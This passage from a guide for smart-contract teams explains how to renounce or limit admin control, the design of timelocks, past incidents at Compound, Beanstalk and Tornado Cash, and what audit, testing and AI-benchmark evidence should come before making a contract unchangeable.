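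Contracts that use roles need a different check. OpenZeppelin's library can count the accounts that hold a role, and if the count is zero, nobody can currently use that role. But the role's administrators can grant it again, so the checker also has to count them, then the administrators of their role, and so on up to a role that administers itself. By default, a single role administers itself and all the others, so anyone who holds it can restore any of them. The power is gone only if every one of these counts is zero and no other function can grant the roles.

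### False and partial renunciation

*Token Ownership & Privileged Functions*, a guide for token buyers by the security firm Dedaub, warns that someone can still control a "renounced" token if it has a separate proxy admin, if a minter or pauser role remains, or if ownership was transferred to an address that the team secretly controls. The last can happen through an ordinary transfer to an address that only looks dead, but not through the standard renounceOwnership call, which always sets the owner to the zero address.

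Some scammers give a second address control over a token before publicly renouncing ownership. *From Programming Bugs to Multimillion-Dollar Scams* calls this "incomplete renouncement". Investors can confirm that the renunciation is real, but the second address can still manipulate the token.

A team can also leave itself a way back by copying faulty code. Mou, Coblenz and Aldrich (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Protocols in Smart Contracts*, examined contracts with a temporary lock, which lets an owner give up control for a set time and then take it back. The contract stores the current owner and, during a lock, the previous one. The flaw works like this:

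1. The owner calls the lock function with a duration of zero. The contract saves the owner's address as the previous owner and sets the current owner to the zero address.
2. The owner calls the unlock function and becomes the current owner again. The contract doesn't erase the saved address.
3. The owner calls renounceOwnership, and the current owner becomes the zero address.
4. The owner calls unlock again. The function checks only that the caller matches the saved address and that the lock has expired, so it restores the owner.

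Mou and colleagues wrote a program to find this pattern and ran it on a random sample of 4,500 contracts from a public collection of about 99,600. It flagged 55, and manual checks confirmed the flaw in 36, or 0.8% of the sample. Thirty-three of the 36 had the same typo in a function name, so most of the developers had probably copied the code from a common source. Most of the sampled contracts had no temporary lock, so 0.8% is not the rate among contracts that had one. The figure also doesn't show how many owners used the flaw to regain control.

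Only the owner can call the lock function, so someone who has renounced ownership can return this way only if they called it beforehand. An outsider can check the blockchain to see whether they did. Looking up the current owner isn't enough, because a temporarily locked contract shows the zero address as its owner, just as a renounced one does.

### From a single key to no administrator

After completing the inventory, the team has to decide how much control to keep over the system. Trail of Bits ranks the possible designs in four levels by how well each withstands key theft, the largest cause of stolen cryptocurrency in 2024.

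At level 1, one key controls everything. If the team needs it often or at short notice, the key may have to be kept on an internet-connected computer. Level 2 replaces that key with a multisig, so a thief has to obtain several keys or trick several people into signing. A successful attacker can still do just as much damage, because the multisig gives them every power at once. Routine changes also need the same signatures as a full upgrade, so the signers regularly use the most dangerous account in the system.

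Level 3 adds delays and divides the powers among at least four roles. The role that upgrades the code needs many signatures and a long wait, and its holders seldom use it. The role for daily operations needs fewer signatures and a shorter wait. A pause role, for emergencies, needs few signatures and no delay. A fourth role can cancel a change during its waiting period, so the team can stop an upgrade that thieves have signed. This works only if someone monitors pending changes. The Beanstalk project had a one-day delay, but nobody was monitoring and an attack went through.

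At level 4 there is no administrator to attack. Trail of Bits gives two reasons for going this far. Several roles and delays complicate a system, which creates new chances for mistakes. Pausing is also becoming less useful, because attackers increasingly send transactions through private channels where defenders can't see them in advance.

Trail of Bits overstates its case when it calls level 4 the "endgame for any mature protocol". The levels measure exposure to stolen keys, and moving to level 4 replaces that risk with the risk of a bug that nobody can fix. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how reliable the code is. Trail of Bits also accepts that the redesign may be almost impossible for many uses. Its examples of projects striving for level 4, Uniswap and Liquity, still have limited controls over fees or incentives.

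### Giving up a power the system needs

A team can't get to level 4 by deleting the keys of a level 3 system. If the people who manage a lending system's accepted assets, risk limits and price feeds delete their keys, the last settings stay in force even as the market changes. If an accepted asset then collapses, nobody can remove it, and borrowers can keep using the worthless tokens as collateral to borrow valuable ones.

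A lending system without administrators has to do each of these jobs in another way. In the design Trail of Bits describes, each market is a separate contract with a fixed set of assets, so adding an asset means launching a new market that users can choose to join. Risk limits are either permanent or set by a formula. Some systems can't work this way. An exchange's storage wallet, for instance, needs someone authorized to send customers their money.

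A team can learn which powers it needs from the blockchain, which records every past use of a privileged function. A year of these records provides a list of upkeep jobs. For each job, the team should be able to explain what will do it once the keys are gone or why it will no longer be necessary. The list won't include needs that have yet to arise, such as replacing a price feed that has never failed.

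Developers can also lock themselves out when they give up only some of their control. A deployer can give up its rights over an OpenZeppelin timelock so that even appointing new key holders has to go through the delay. If the accounts that propose or carry out changes later become unavailable, nobody can replace them, and every contract under the timelock is stuck indefinitely. Before giving up those rights, the team needs enough spare key holders that it can still make changes after losing a few.

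If a power is necessary but too broad, the team can narrow it without altering the original contract by transferring ownership to a small immutable contract that forwards only certain calls. The new contract might let a multisig set the fee between 0 and 1% and switch between three named price feeds. If it can't forward an upgrade or a transfer of ownership, nobody can use those powers again. It needs as careful a review as any other permanent code.

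### Rehearsing, executing and verifying

Rehearsing on a test network shows whether the transactions work, but not whether the inventory is complete, because a fresh test deployment lacks the roles the team has granted since launch. A private copy of the live blockchain's current state includes those roles. After renouncing control on the copy, the team should try every privileged function from every former holder's address and confirm that each attempt fails. It should then make ordinary deposits and withdrawals, move the clock forward, and see what happens when a price feed stops.

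On the day it renounces its keys, the team first sets the final fees and limits, collects what it is owed and makes sure nothing is paused. It then gives up the minor powers, leaving the power to upgrade, and any role that can grant it, until last. Anyone who can upgrade the code can write a new version that restores the other powers. This lets the team repair a mistake made along the way, but it also means users shouldn't rely on any of the earlier steps until the upgrade power is gone.

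To check that admin powers are gone, outsiders need the address of every contract in the system, source code that matches the running code, and a list of the transactions that removed each power. They can then read the owners, count the role holders, look for past uses of a lock function, and simulate an upgrade to see whether it fails. Dedaub, which offers a free automatic scanner, advises checking the compiled code on the blockchain instead of trusting a "renounced" label. It also points out that a clean scan of an upgradeable token holds only until the next upgrade.

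### How many contracts can still change

Most contracts on Ethereum are not upgradeable. In *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design*, Qasse, Hamdaqa and Jónsson (2024) searched 44 million contracts for the distinctive code and storage locations of seven proxy standards, with a catch-all category for other upgradeable proxies. They found that 3% were upgradeable proxies. *Characterizing Ethereum Upgradable Smart Contracts and Their Security Implications* (2024) used a different method and found a similar share, 1,866,904 of 60.3 million contracts. Those proxies came from only 4,964 distinct pieces of code, because automated factories produce copies in bulk.

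Studies agree less on how common proxies are overall. Zhang, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Proxy Contracts at the Ethereum Ecosystem Scale*, analysed the compiled code of 62.6 million contracts and classed 3.25% as proxies, about a fifth of which can never change their working code. Ebrahimi and colleagues identified proxies by their behaviour in past transactions and classed 14.2% of 50.8 million contracts as proxies. Both groups report near-perfect accuracy on their own test samples, so they probably defined proxies differently.

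Few owners use the power to upgrade. Qasse and colleagues found upgrades in 0.34% of upgradeable contracts, and Zhang and colleagues in 1.76%. Qasse and colleagues' figure is probably an undercount, because they searched the logs for nine particular announcements and would have missed upgrades announced in another form. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* reports about 10%, but it started from contracts that had already run code from more than one address.

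Establishing who holds these powers is harder. Lin and colleagues ran an automatic detector on the source code of 244,424 contracts and found at least one of the six defects it checks for in 82,446, about a third. More than 80% of the defects involved control by a single key. In hand-checked samples, 93.7% of the detector's reports were correct, and it missed 14.6% of the real defects. These figures cover every kind of administrative power, so they don't show what share of upgradeable contracts one person could rewrite.

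All these figures count contracts, not the money in them. In the activity data that Qasse and colleagues collected, 90.16% of contracts had only one transaction, usually their own creation. Hardly anybody therefore uses a typical immutable contract, and its developer may never have considered whether to keep control.

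## Timelocks: giving up the power to act at once

A team that still needs to repair its code can keep the power to change it but give up the power to do so without notice. To do this, the team makes a timelock the owner of the contract, so that only the timelock can call the privileged functions.

### How a change gets through

In the standard version, which OpenZeppelin's *Timelock Controller* documents, a proposer schedules an operation, meaning the exact call the timelock will make. After waiting at least the minimum delay, an executor can trigger the operation. Until someone does, a canceller can delete it, and a proposer who schedules it again has to restart the wait.

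In the lending system Compound, holders of the voting token, COMP, must approve a change before it enters the timelock. The table compares the two arrangements, using Compound's published rules.

| Step | OpenZeppelin's standard timelock | Compound |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Any account with the proposer role | Any address to which holders have delegated 25,000 COMP |
| Approve | No further approval | Two days of review, then a three-day vote that needs a majority and at least 400,000 votes in favour |
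| Queue | Happens when the proposer schedules the operation | Anyone, once the vote has passed |
| Wait | At least the minimum delay | Two days |
| Execute | Any account with the executor role, or anyone at all if the team opens that role | Anyone |
| Cancel | Any account with the canceller role | The proposer, or anyone if the proposer's delegated votes fall below the threshold |

Two details of the standard version can surprise a team. First, the initial proposers also become cancellers. A thief who steals a proposer's key can cancel whatever the team schedules, including the operation that would remove the thief's role. The team can also cancel the thief's operations, so each side can block the other from changing anything. Second, an operation that is ready never expires. A team could schedule an upgrade in January and execute it in June without further notice, and anyone who deposited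 in between would have known about it only if they had read the timelock's old entries. At Compound, an approved change expires if nobody executes it in time.

### When a delay protects users

A delay helps only people who learn of a change and understand it. The announcement is an entry in a public log that few depositors read, and the entry for an upgrade may show little more than the address of the new code, so someone has to watch the log, read the code and warn everyone else.

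Users then have to get their money out. Suppose a bridge, a contract that moves assets between blockchains, holds $120 million and pays out at most $10 million a day. Its timelock lasts seven days, and users need one day to hear of a bad upgrade. In the remaining six days $60 million can leave, and the other $60 million is still there when the new code takes over. For everyone to get out, the delay has to be at least:

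time to notice + time to process a withdrawal + total assets ÷ daily limit

For this bridge, the total is 1 + 0 + 12 = 13 days. If each withdrawal also takes seven days to complete, as on many rollups, the total rises to 20 days, and no user can complete a withdrawal before a seven-day timelock ends.

Fewer people will want to leave over a harmless change. If the owners of 40% of the deposits object to a new fee, they can withdraw their $48 million before it takes effect. But the team should plan for an upgrade that steals everything, and a hostile proposer with deposits of their own can use up the daily limit by withdrawing first. Users who know that only half the money can be withdrawn in time also have a reason to withdraw theirs after any announcement they don't understand.

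Lending systems have a similar limit even if nobody sets one, because much of the money is out on loan. *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021), from the project's newsletter, Compound Digest, reports that in mid-October 2021 Compound's users had supplied $18.5 billion, 21% of it in the dollar token USDC, and borrowers owed $7.5 billion, 43% of it in USDC. About $3.2 billion of the $3.9 billion of USDC supplied was therefore out on loan, and users could have withdrawn only about a sixth of the USDC before borrowers started repaying. Many borrowers would have hurried to repay to get their collateral back, but the wait after a vote was only two days.

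The delay also has to cover every route to a change. If one route takes 30 days and another takes one, users have only one day's warning. Compound reduced the risk that withdrawals would be frozen during the wait by limiting the powers of its "pause guardian", a multisig. The guardian can stop new deposits, borrowing, transfers and the seizure of collateral, but not withdrawals or repayments. OpenZeppelin (2019) reviewed the arrangement and found one exception, for markets whose underlying asset was itself a Compound deposit token.

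### Compound's faulty upgrade

The same delay also applies to repairs. This was costly for Compound in September 2021, when the code that pays its users rewards in COMP had a fault.

Tyler Loewen, a community developer, had written an upgrade that set separate reward rates for lenders and borrowers and fixed some older bugs. Loewen's proposal, *Split COMP rewards distribution and bug fixes*, said that Compound Labs, the company that first built the system, had reviewed the work and that the code had run on a test network for nearly a month. Token holders approved it by 729,781 votes to none, and it took effect on 29 September.

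BlockSec's *[The Butterfly Effect] The Compound Security Incident Caused by a Bugfix* (2021) traces the fault to a single comparison. The code keeps a running index for each market and, whenever a user is paid, records its value as that user's index. The user's next reward is the difference between the two indexes, multiplied by the user's deposit. To fix an older bug, the upgrade started the index of certain markets at 10^36. Each user's index should have started there too, but the code set it only if the market's index was greater than 10^36. In six markets it was equal to 10^36, so some users' indexes stayed at zero and the code paid them for the whole 10^36. One user received about 4,467 COMP, worth roughly $1.3 million, in a single transaction.

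Users' deposits were safe, but nobody could stop the payments. The pause guardian could not pause reward claims, and any change to the code took seven days. The timelock accounted for only two of those days, so a repair would have taken five even without it.

At first the loss seemed limited to about 280,000 COMP, the amount in the faulty contract. But anyone could call a function that topped the contract up from a reserve. Some developers knew this, and a contributor to another project said the plan had been to "keep shush and hope nobody discovers it for a week", according to CoinDesk's *$22M Drained From Compound Contract That Was Hit for $80M Last Week* (2021). On 3 October someone called the function, which added about 202,000 COMP, then worth about $66 million. Users drained $22 million of that the same day. About 42% of all the COMP at risk entered the contract while the repair was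 waiting.

Within hours of finding the bug, developers had proposed a stopgap that would have switched the rewards off. It passed by 1,045,810 votes to 162,221, but the proposer cancelled it on 6 October because it would have made every claim fail, breaking other applications that collect rewards automatically. Some opponents had argued that uninterrupted service mattered more than the remaining tokens, according to Tally Newsletter's *Issue 47*. A second proposal, which corrected the fault without making claims fail, took effect on 8 October, nine days after the faulty upgrade.

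By mid-October users had returned 163,000 COMP, about 45% of what they had wrongly claimed, and still held about 200,000. Another 130,000 had stayed in the contract unclaimed. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* valued the returned tokens at about $50 million and the unclaimed ones at about $40 million. Compound could not force anyone to return the tokens. Its founder, Robert Leshner, threatened to report recipients to the US tax authorities and then apologised, as Bloomberg's *DeFi Platform's Mistaken Token Giveaway Climbs to $160 Million* recounts.

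A faster process would have saved only part of this money. Users took about $80 million in the first few days, and even a one-day repair might have come too late to save much of that, but it would have come well before the top-up of 3 October. The delay also didn't help anyone catch the fault beforehand, although the code was public for the full week before it took effect.

### Stopping without changing

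Compound was right to limit its emergency stop. The pause guardian could stop functions but not alter them, and only the timelock could restart them (OpenZeppelin, 2022). A thief with the guardian's keys could have interrupted service but not taken deposits. The stop failed in 2021 because it didn't cover rewards. A team can look for such gaps by listing every function that pays anything out and checking who can halt each one. The stop should also disrupt other software as little as possible. For example, another application can more easily handle a claim that pays nothing for a week than a claim that fails.

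An emergency stop that exempts withdrawals can't halt a thief who has found a flaw in the withdrawal code, but one that includes them can trap users' funds. As a compromise, Buterin proposes letting any single council member delay withdrawals by one or two weeks. He assumes that each member has an independent 10% chance of being broken. With eight members, the chance that all are broken and nobody stops an attack is one in 100 million, but the chance that at least one is broken, and might delay withdrawals for no reason, is 1 − 0.9^8, or 57%.

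Users therefore have to be able to tolerate a false alarm. If all eight members could take turns freezing withdrawals for two weeks each, they could block them for 16 weeks, so the code should limit how often anyone can use the power. A freeze also uses up the exit window. The bridge that needed 13 days' notice would need 27 to allow for one two-week freeze, unless the freeze also paused the timelock.

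Some evidence suggests that an emergency stop can be narrow without being weaker. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) analysed 705 exploits and found that interventions limited to one account or feature contained the damage at least as well as those that halted a whole application or blockchain, and were slightly faster at the median. This may partly be because a narrow stop is mainly an option when the problem is narrow. Slides for the same study give response times of about 30 minutes for key holders, 60 to 90 minutes for councils and days for full votes. Success rates were higher for the slower methods, at 38%, 54% and 88% respectively, but the figure for votes is based on five cases, some of which involved recovering money afterwards, so it is a poor reason to rely on a vote while a theft is under way.

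A veto can stop a hostile upgrade that voters have missed or that an attacker has forced through. By April 2025 Compound's multisig could also cancel malicious proposals, according to cylon, PGov and RexShinka (2025), who drew up new procedures for it. A veto would not have helped in September 2021, when everyone who voted thought the upgrade was sound, and it can't speed up a repair. Whoever holds a veto can also block every repair, so voters need a way to replace the holder that the holder can't veto.

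The remaining remedy is a faster path that requires more signers. Four of eight signers might approve a change that waits seven days, while seven of eight could make one immediately. This would have let Compound correct its comparison on the first day. But users are then guaranteed no notice, and the delay protects them only against groups of fewer than seven signers. The team can reduce the danger by restricting what the fast path can do. After the bug, a member of Compound's forum proposed a rollback that could only reverse a flawed proposal's changes. Users would at least have already had a chance to inspect the code it restored.

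These tools also work in combination. In *Rectifying Administrated ERC20 Tokens*, Ivanov, Guo and Yan (2021) estimated that almost 90% of ERC20 tokens, Ethereum's most common type, gave an owner power over other people's holdings. They built a code library that lets owners keep these powers but limits them through delayed changes, a board of trustees and a safer form of pause.

### When voters are the threat

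Many teams give token holders control of the timelock, as Compound did. This removes the team's control but gives the same power to anyone who can gather enough votes. Compound required at least 400,000 votes to pass a proposal. That many cost about $130 million at early October 2021 prices, or 0.7% of the $18.5 billion that users had supplied. Buying them would have pushed the price up, and the buyer would have met opposition, since about a million votes went to each of that month's repair proposals. Still, a majority of votes can be worth far less than the assets it controls, and the timelock only delays what the majority decides.

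Beanstalk, which issued a token meant to hold the value of a dollar, lost its users' money this way in April 2022. According to Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability*, Beanstalk could approve a change through an ordinary route, which took a full voting period, or through an emergency route for proposals that were at least 24 hours old and had two-thirds of the votes. Sophos' *Beanstalk cryptocurrency heist* recounts that on 16 April an attacker submitted two proposals disguised as a $250,000 donation to Ukrainian relief.

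The next day the attacker took out a flash loan, a very large loan that must be repaid within the same transaction. The attacker used it to buy two-thirds of the votes, approve the proposals and empty the contract, then repaid it, all in that one transaction. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) put the theft at about $77 million of users' assets. Halborn's *Explained* gives the project's total loss as $181 million, of which the attacker kept $76 million.

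Beanstalk's one-day delay was in the wrong place. It ran before the decisive vote, when users could see only a proposal that looked like a donation and had little support. The theft followed the vote immediately, so users had no time to exit. A delay after approval would have let the public see the attacker's votes and given the developers time to pause the system, which they did only after the money had gone. Compound's rules prevent anyone from voting with tokens borrowed for a single transaction, because they count only the votes that each address held when voting opened.

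Tornado Cash, a service that mixes deposits to hide where they came from, lost control of its governance in May 2023 despite a two-day wait after each vote. The attacker presented a proposal as a near copy of one that voters had already accepted. After they approved it, the attacker deleted the proposal's contract and put different code at the same address, using an exception to the rule that code at an address never changes. When the proposal ran, the new code gave the attacker more votes than all the legitimate voters combined. Ethereum closed the loophole in 2024.

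People had two days to inspect the proposed code, but different code ran. A timelock can prevent this by recording a fingerprint of the code when someone proposes it and blocking any code that doesn't match. The attacker could take tokens that voters had locked up, but couldn't reach the original deposit pools, because nobody had the power to change them. A few days later the attacker proposed returning control, and the proposal passed.

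### Choosing a delay

The exit formula gives the shortest delay that lets every user leave. The longest delay a team can accept depends on how much damage a known fault does before the repair takes effect. Without an emergency stop, these two limits conflict. The bridge's users need 13 days to all leave, but a thief who can withdraw $10 million a day will empty it in 12. In general, a delay long enough for every user to leave through a limited channel is also long enough for a thief to take everything through it. A team that wants to promise a full exit therefore needs someone who can stop a theft immediately.

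*Issue 47* raised the argument that delays can be shorter while a few established holders control most of the votes, because a hostile vote is then less likely. But depositors also need protection from those holders. It makes more sense to vary the delay according to the change, as in the Trail of Bits design with separate roles, and keep the full delay for new code.

The last decision is whether to make the delay impossible to shorten. Compound's timelock has a hard-coded minimum, so voters can't go below it by changing a setting. A fixed minimum helps most when users can't leave quickly, but the right delay changes as a system grows. If deposits in the bridge doubled to $240 million, its minimum would rise from 13 days to 25. The code should therefore let the team lengthen the delay, up to a ceiling. Without a ceiling, an attacker who won a single vote could set the delay to a century and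 prevent any repair.

A permanent minimum delay offers little protection while the timelock can still transfer the contract to a new owner. Before removing that ability, the team should test its emergency stop against every function that pays money out, because any fault the stop doesn't cover can't be repaired until the full delay has passed.

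## What evidence should come before a contract is made unchangeable

Deleting the upgrade key makes repairs impossible, so the team must first judge how likely it is that a serious flaw remains. In the earlier two-year example, renouncing control was worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a flaw was below about 3.3%. In Buterin's model of rollups, the limit was about one in 41,000. Teams have several ways to look for flaws, but none can show on its own that the risk is as low as one in 41,000.

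### Audits, contests and bounties

In an audit, a security firm reads the code for a few weeks and reports the flaws it finds. Trail of Bits' *Uniswap v4 Core Security Assessment* (2024), which covers the latest version of a large exchange, took three weeks from first call to draft report. A reported flaw is good evidence, since anyone can check it. A short list of flaws is harder to interpret, because the code may be sound or its flaws may be hard to find. Several firms had audited the exchange Balancer before it lost over $120 million to a rounding error in November 2025, as Xiao, Killian and colleagues recount in a study of AI agents.

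Additional audits help less than their number suggests, because reviewers tend to miss the same flaws. If nine audits each caught half of all flaws independently of the others, together they would miss only one flaw in 512. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, tested AI agents on 22 flaws that thieves had exploited after the models' release. Judged by its best result, each of five models spotted between 30% and 65% of the flaws. If their misses had been independent, all five would have missed about one flaw in 39, so probably at most one of the 22, but they all missed four. Human auditors may differ from each other more than AI models do, but they also study the same past attacks and read the same documentation.

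A team can roughly estimate how many flaws remain in a contract by having two firms review the same version without seeing each other's reports. Suppose one firm finds ten flaws and the other finds eight, with four on both lists. The second firm caught 40% of the flaws the first firm found, so its eight are probably about 40% of the total, which would be 20. The firms found 14 between them, leaving about six. The true number is probably higher, because both firms miss the flaws that are hardest to find.

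Public contests bring in more people to read the code. Anyone can report flaws during a fixed period, and the organisers pay according to severity. It is encouraging if nobody finds a serious flaw, but the number of sign-ups is a poor measure of how many people worked through the hardest parts of the code.

A bug bounty is a standing reward for reporting a flaw privately. It lasts longer than a contest, but someone who finds a flaw may gain more by exploiting it. Uniswap's bounty pays up to $15.5 million, while OpenZeppelin put the assets in Uniswap at over $6 billion in December 2024, about 400 times as much. An unclaimed bounty is therefore better evidence that honest searchers have found nothing than that thieves have found nothing. Bounties are most useful before the team deletes the upgrade key. Afterwards the team can't repair a reported flaw, and a public warning to users would also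 alert thieves that there is one to find.

### Tests, proofs and second implementations

In fuzz testing, a program calls the contract with huge numbers of random inputs and checks that certain rules always hold, such as that the contract never owes users more than it has. Fuzzing often finds combinations that no reviewer would think of, but it can still miss flaws that occur only under rare conditions. If one random sequence of calls in a trillion triggers a flaw, a billion runs have about a 0.1% chance of finding it. Modern tools improve the odds by building on inputs that reach new parts of the code.

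Formal verification mathematically proves that the code meets a written specification for every possible input, so it would cover even a one-in-a-trillion sequence of inputs. However, the specification can omit something important. Uniswap v4 requires every transaction to settle its debts with the contract that holds the pools. Trail of Bits' *Building secure Uniswap v4 hooks* (2026) lists seven recurring failures in code that other developers add to v4, including accounting bugs that satisfy this rule but can still send money to the wrong person.

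Proofs can also rest on assumptions that later turn out to be false. Many systems that prove Ethereum transactions correct depend on unproven mathematical conjectures. In *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, Kadianakis (2025) reports that researchers had recently disproved some of them. A system advertised as having 100 bits of security might have only 80. Each bit doubles an attacker's work, so losing 20 bits makes a forgery about a million times easier. Kadianakis sets a target of 128 bits without relying on such conjectures by the end of 2026. He expects formal verification to be most useful once the designs settle, because the specifications have to match the deployed code. A team that plans to freeze a contract should therefore stop changing the code, verify the final version, and only then delete the key.

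Another approach is to have separate teams write the same component and require their versions to agree. If three versions each have an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least two fail is about 0.03%. A 0.1% chance of a mistake common to all three, perhaps in their shared specification, would raise the total to about 0.13%. In a post that Coinlive translated, Buterin says he suspects that in the first few years every rollup without an override will combine several proof systems in this way. With only two versions, a disagreement doesn't show which is right, so the contract has to refuse the transaction. That could trap users' money permanently if nobody can change the code.

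### What a clean record can support

Teams often cite years of operation without a theft as evidence of safety. If each trial has a chance r of failure, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − r)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for r gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate that is still plausible given that record. For large n, it is about 3/n.

| Clean record | 95% upper bound on the yearly chance of failure |
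|---|---|
| 6 months | 99.75% |
| 3 years | 63% |
| 10 years | 26% |
| 90 years | 3.3% |
| 3,000 years | 0.1% |

Three years without a failure can't rule out that a contract is more likely than not to fail each year. Supporting Buterin's limit of a 1 in 41,000 chance of failure per year would take about 123,000 years without a failure, so a claim like that needs other evidence.

The number of transactions a contract has handled is a poor measure of its security, because people making ordinary transactions aren't looking for flaws. Uniswap Labs, the company behind the exchange, reports that versions 2 and 3 handled over 465 million swaps without a hack. By the 3/n rule, the chance of failure per swap is below one in 155 million, a much better figure than counting years produces. But the relevant trials are serious attempts by capable attackers, and nobody can count those, since attackers can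 test their ideas on a private copy of the blockchain.

Wang's "BattleTested" label for rollups, which requires six months of operation with over $100 million at stake, has the same weakness. A contract that averaged six thefts a year would still have a 5% chance of getting through six months without one. The amount at stake is more informative than the length of time, because $100 million gives skilled thieves a good reason to look for bugs. Buterin replied that L2BEAT should display the audits and maturity of each proof system, so that rollups using the same one can share the evidence. L2BEAT is researching a separate measure of safety from bugs, but hasn't worked out how to review the audits of so many projects. The label works best as a minimum requirement for deleting the key.

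A clean record is more useful when combined with other evidence. Suppose that after its audits a team estimates a 10% chance of a fatal flaw, and that attackers would have a 50% chance of finding such a flaw in any year. After three clean years, the chance that the flaw exists is 0.1 × 0.5³ / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5³), or 1.4%. If attackers had only a 10% chance of finding it each year, the chance that it exists would be 7.5%.

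The risk of a theft in the fourth year is about 0.7% in both cases. But if a new tool then lets attackers find any such flaw immediately, the risk rises to 1.4% in one case and 7.5% in the other. A developer who gives up control permanently should therefore care more about whether a flaw exists than about how soon today's attackers would find it.

### Uniswap v4

The core contracts of Uniswap v4 cannot be upgraded, and Uniswap Labs put v4 through unusually extensive security checks before launching it in January 2025. According to Uniswap Labs' *$15.5M Bug Bounty for Uniswap v4* (2024), six firms carried out nine audits. OpenZeppelin, one of the six, says its audits found critical issues that were resolved before launch.

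A public contest followed, running from 4 to 30 September 2024 (Adams, 2024, *$2.35M Prize Pool for v4 Security Competition*). More than 500 people took part and found no critical flaws. The $15.5 million bounty opened on 26 November and had turned up none by launch either. Teams should look for this pattern, in which serious findings come early and then stop. If the last review before launch had found a critical flaw, there would have been good reason to expect more.

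The programme did not cover everything a v4 user might depend on. Developers can attach hooks to a pool, which are separate contracts that run extra code before or after each trade. The bounty excluded contracts written by third parties. In May 2025 Cork Protocol lost $11 million, mainly because its own hook did not check who was calling it, as Dedaub's *The $11M Cork Protocol Hack* explains. Someone who deposits in a pool with a hook needs evidence about the hook as well.

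The clean records of versions 2 and 3 are also weak evidence about v4's new code. Each v3 pool was a separate contract, but a single v4 contract contains all the pools on a blockchain (OpenZeppelin, 2024), so a flaw in it could affect every one of them. Traders had exchanged $180 billion through v4 by September 2025, according to *Uniswap Foundation Ecosystem Update* (Walsh, 2025), but this figure measures use and has the same limits as a count of swaps. Cantina, which ran the contest, has kept a bounty open since launch.

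### How evidence ages

Code that can't be changed keeps its flaws while attackers get better tools. Zcash, a cryptocurrency with private transactions, came close to this kind of disaster in 2026. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) describes a flaw that would have let anyone create unlimited counterfeit coins in its main private pool. The flaw had been there since May 2022, and many of the world's best cryptographers had missed it. Hornby, whom a Zcash developer group had hired to look for such problems, found it on 29 May 2026 with an AI model released the day before.

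Zcash's developers could still change the code, and they fixed the flaw within days. That June, a thief took about $2.1 million from Aztec Connect, a retired contract whose developers had renounced its keys. Halborn notes that no repair was possible. Zcash's record may also look cleaner than it is, because its transactions are private and nobody can prove cryptographically that counterfeiters hadn't already used the flaw, although Wilcox and colleagues consider it unlikely.

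Several teams have measured how well AI agents find and exploit flaws in smart contracts. In December 2025, Xiao and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a set of 405 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. Each agent got the source code, a private copy of the blockchain and an hour to make a profit. Ten models, with eight attempts each, together exploited 207 of the contracts. Some of these thefts may have appeared in the models' training data, but the models also succeeded on 19 of the 34 contracts that thieves had robbed after that data ended.

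Xiao and colleagues then ran two of the models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in simulated thefts. A real thief exploited one of the flaws four days after the models discovered it. Scanning with GPT-5, one of the two models, cost $1.22 per contract. At that price, scanning a contract that holds $1 million is worthwhile for a thief even if the chance of emptying it is one in 800,000.

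OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a benchmark of 117 serious flaws from 40 audits, with separate tests for finding, fixing and exploiting them. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on exploiting flaws, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. Agents were worse at finding flaws. Peng and colleagues retested 26 combinations of model and software on an earlier list of 120 flaws, and the best found 47.5%. OpenZeppelin (2026) warns that the models had probably seen many of the audit reports in training, and that at least four of the flaws listed as serious can't be exploited, so an agent that correctly ignored those four would have lost marks.

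Peng and colleagues also gave five agents six hours to exploit each of their 22 recent real flaws. None of the 110 attempts made a profit. Two months later, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had exploited all 12 contracts in an updated SCONE-bench. The contracts came from thefts reported in 2026. The model stole $35 million in simulation, about $15 million more than the next-best model. Among recent Anthropic models, the simulated total had been doubling every 0.7 months.

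The difference is partly due to the newer model and partly due to how the agents were tested. Cheng and colleagues counted the best of eight attempts, while Peng and colleagues made their agents collect the blockchain data themselves. An older model, Claude Opus 4.5, had already exploited 13 of 20 recent contracts in Xiao and colleagues' set-up. A team that tries one agent once and sees it fail has learned very little about what a determined attacker could do.

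Before deleting its key, a team should run the strongest tools it can get on the final code, with many attempts and all the help an attacker would have. But it should not read too much into a clean result. If the chance of a flaw was 10% beforehand, a clean scan by a tool that finds 47.5% of flaws lowers it only to about 5.5%. Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months of May 2026. A team that knows a much better tool is months away has a strong reason to wait for it.

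### Limiting deposits

If a team can't show that a flaw is unlikely enough, it can limit how much money a flaw would put at risk. Xiao and colleagues found that the amount stolen depended mainly on how much the contract held, and that none of their complexity measures predicted it. A cap on total deposits limits the loss even if nobody notices the attack, whereas a daily limit on withdrawals only slows the thief down.

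A cap on deposits doesn't change how safe a contract must be for deleting the key to be worthwhile, but it does limit the loss if the team misjudges the risk. Suppose permanence attracts extra use worth 1% of deposits a year, and a theft would take everything. Deleting the key is then worthwhile only if the yearly chance of theft is below 1%, whether the contract holds $5 million or $500 million. A team that believes the chance is 0.5% but can't rule out 5% may reasonably take that gamble with $5 million. It might even set aside enough to repay everyone, which it couldn't do with $500 million.

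Caps need careful design, since they will be permanent too. If a cap is set in ether, the dollar amount at risk triples when the price of ether triples. Ten copies of a contract, each capped at $10 million, expose up to $100 million to the same flaw. If the cap rises automatically, it will rise regardless of what the team has learned since launch, but if the team holds a key that can raise it, the team still has some control over the contract. The team could instead keep the cap fixed and launch a new, reviewed contract when the old one fills up.

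### A checklist for each power

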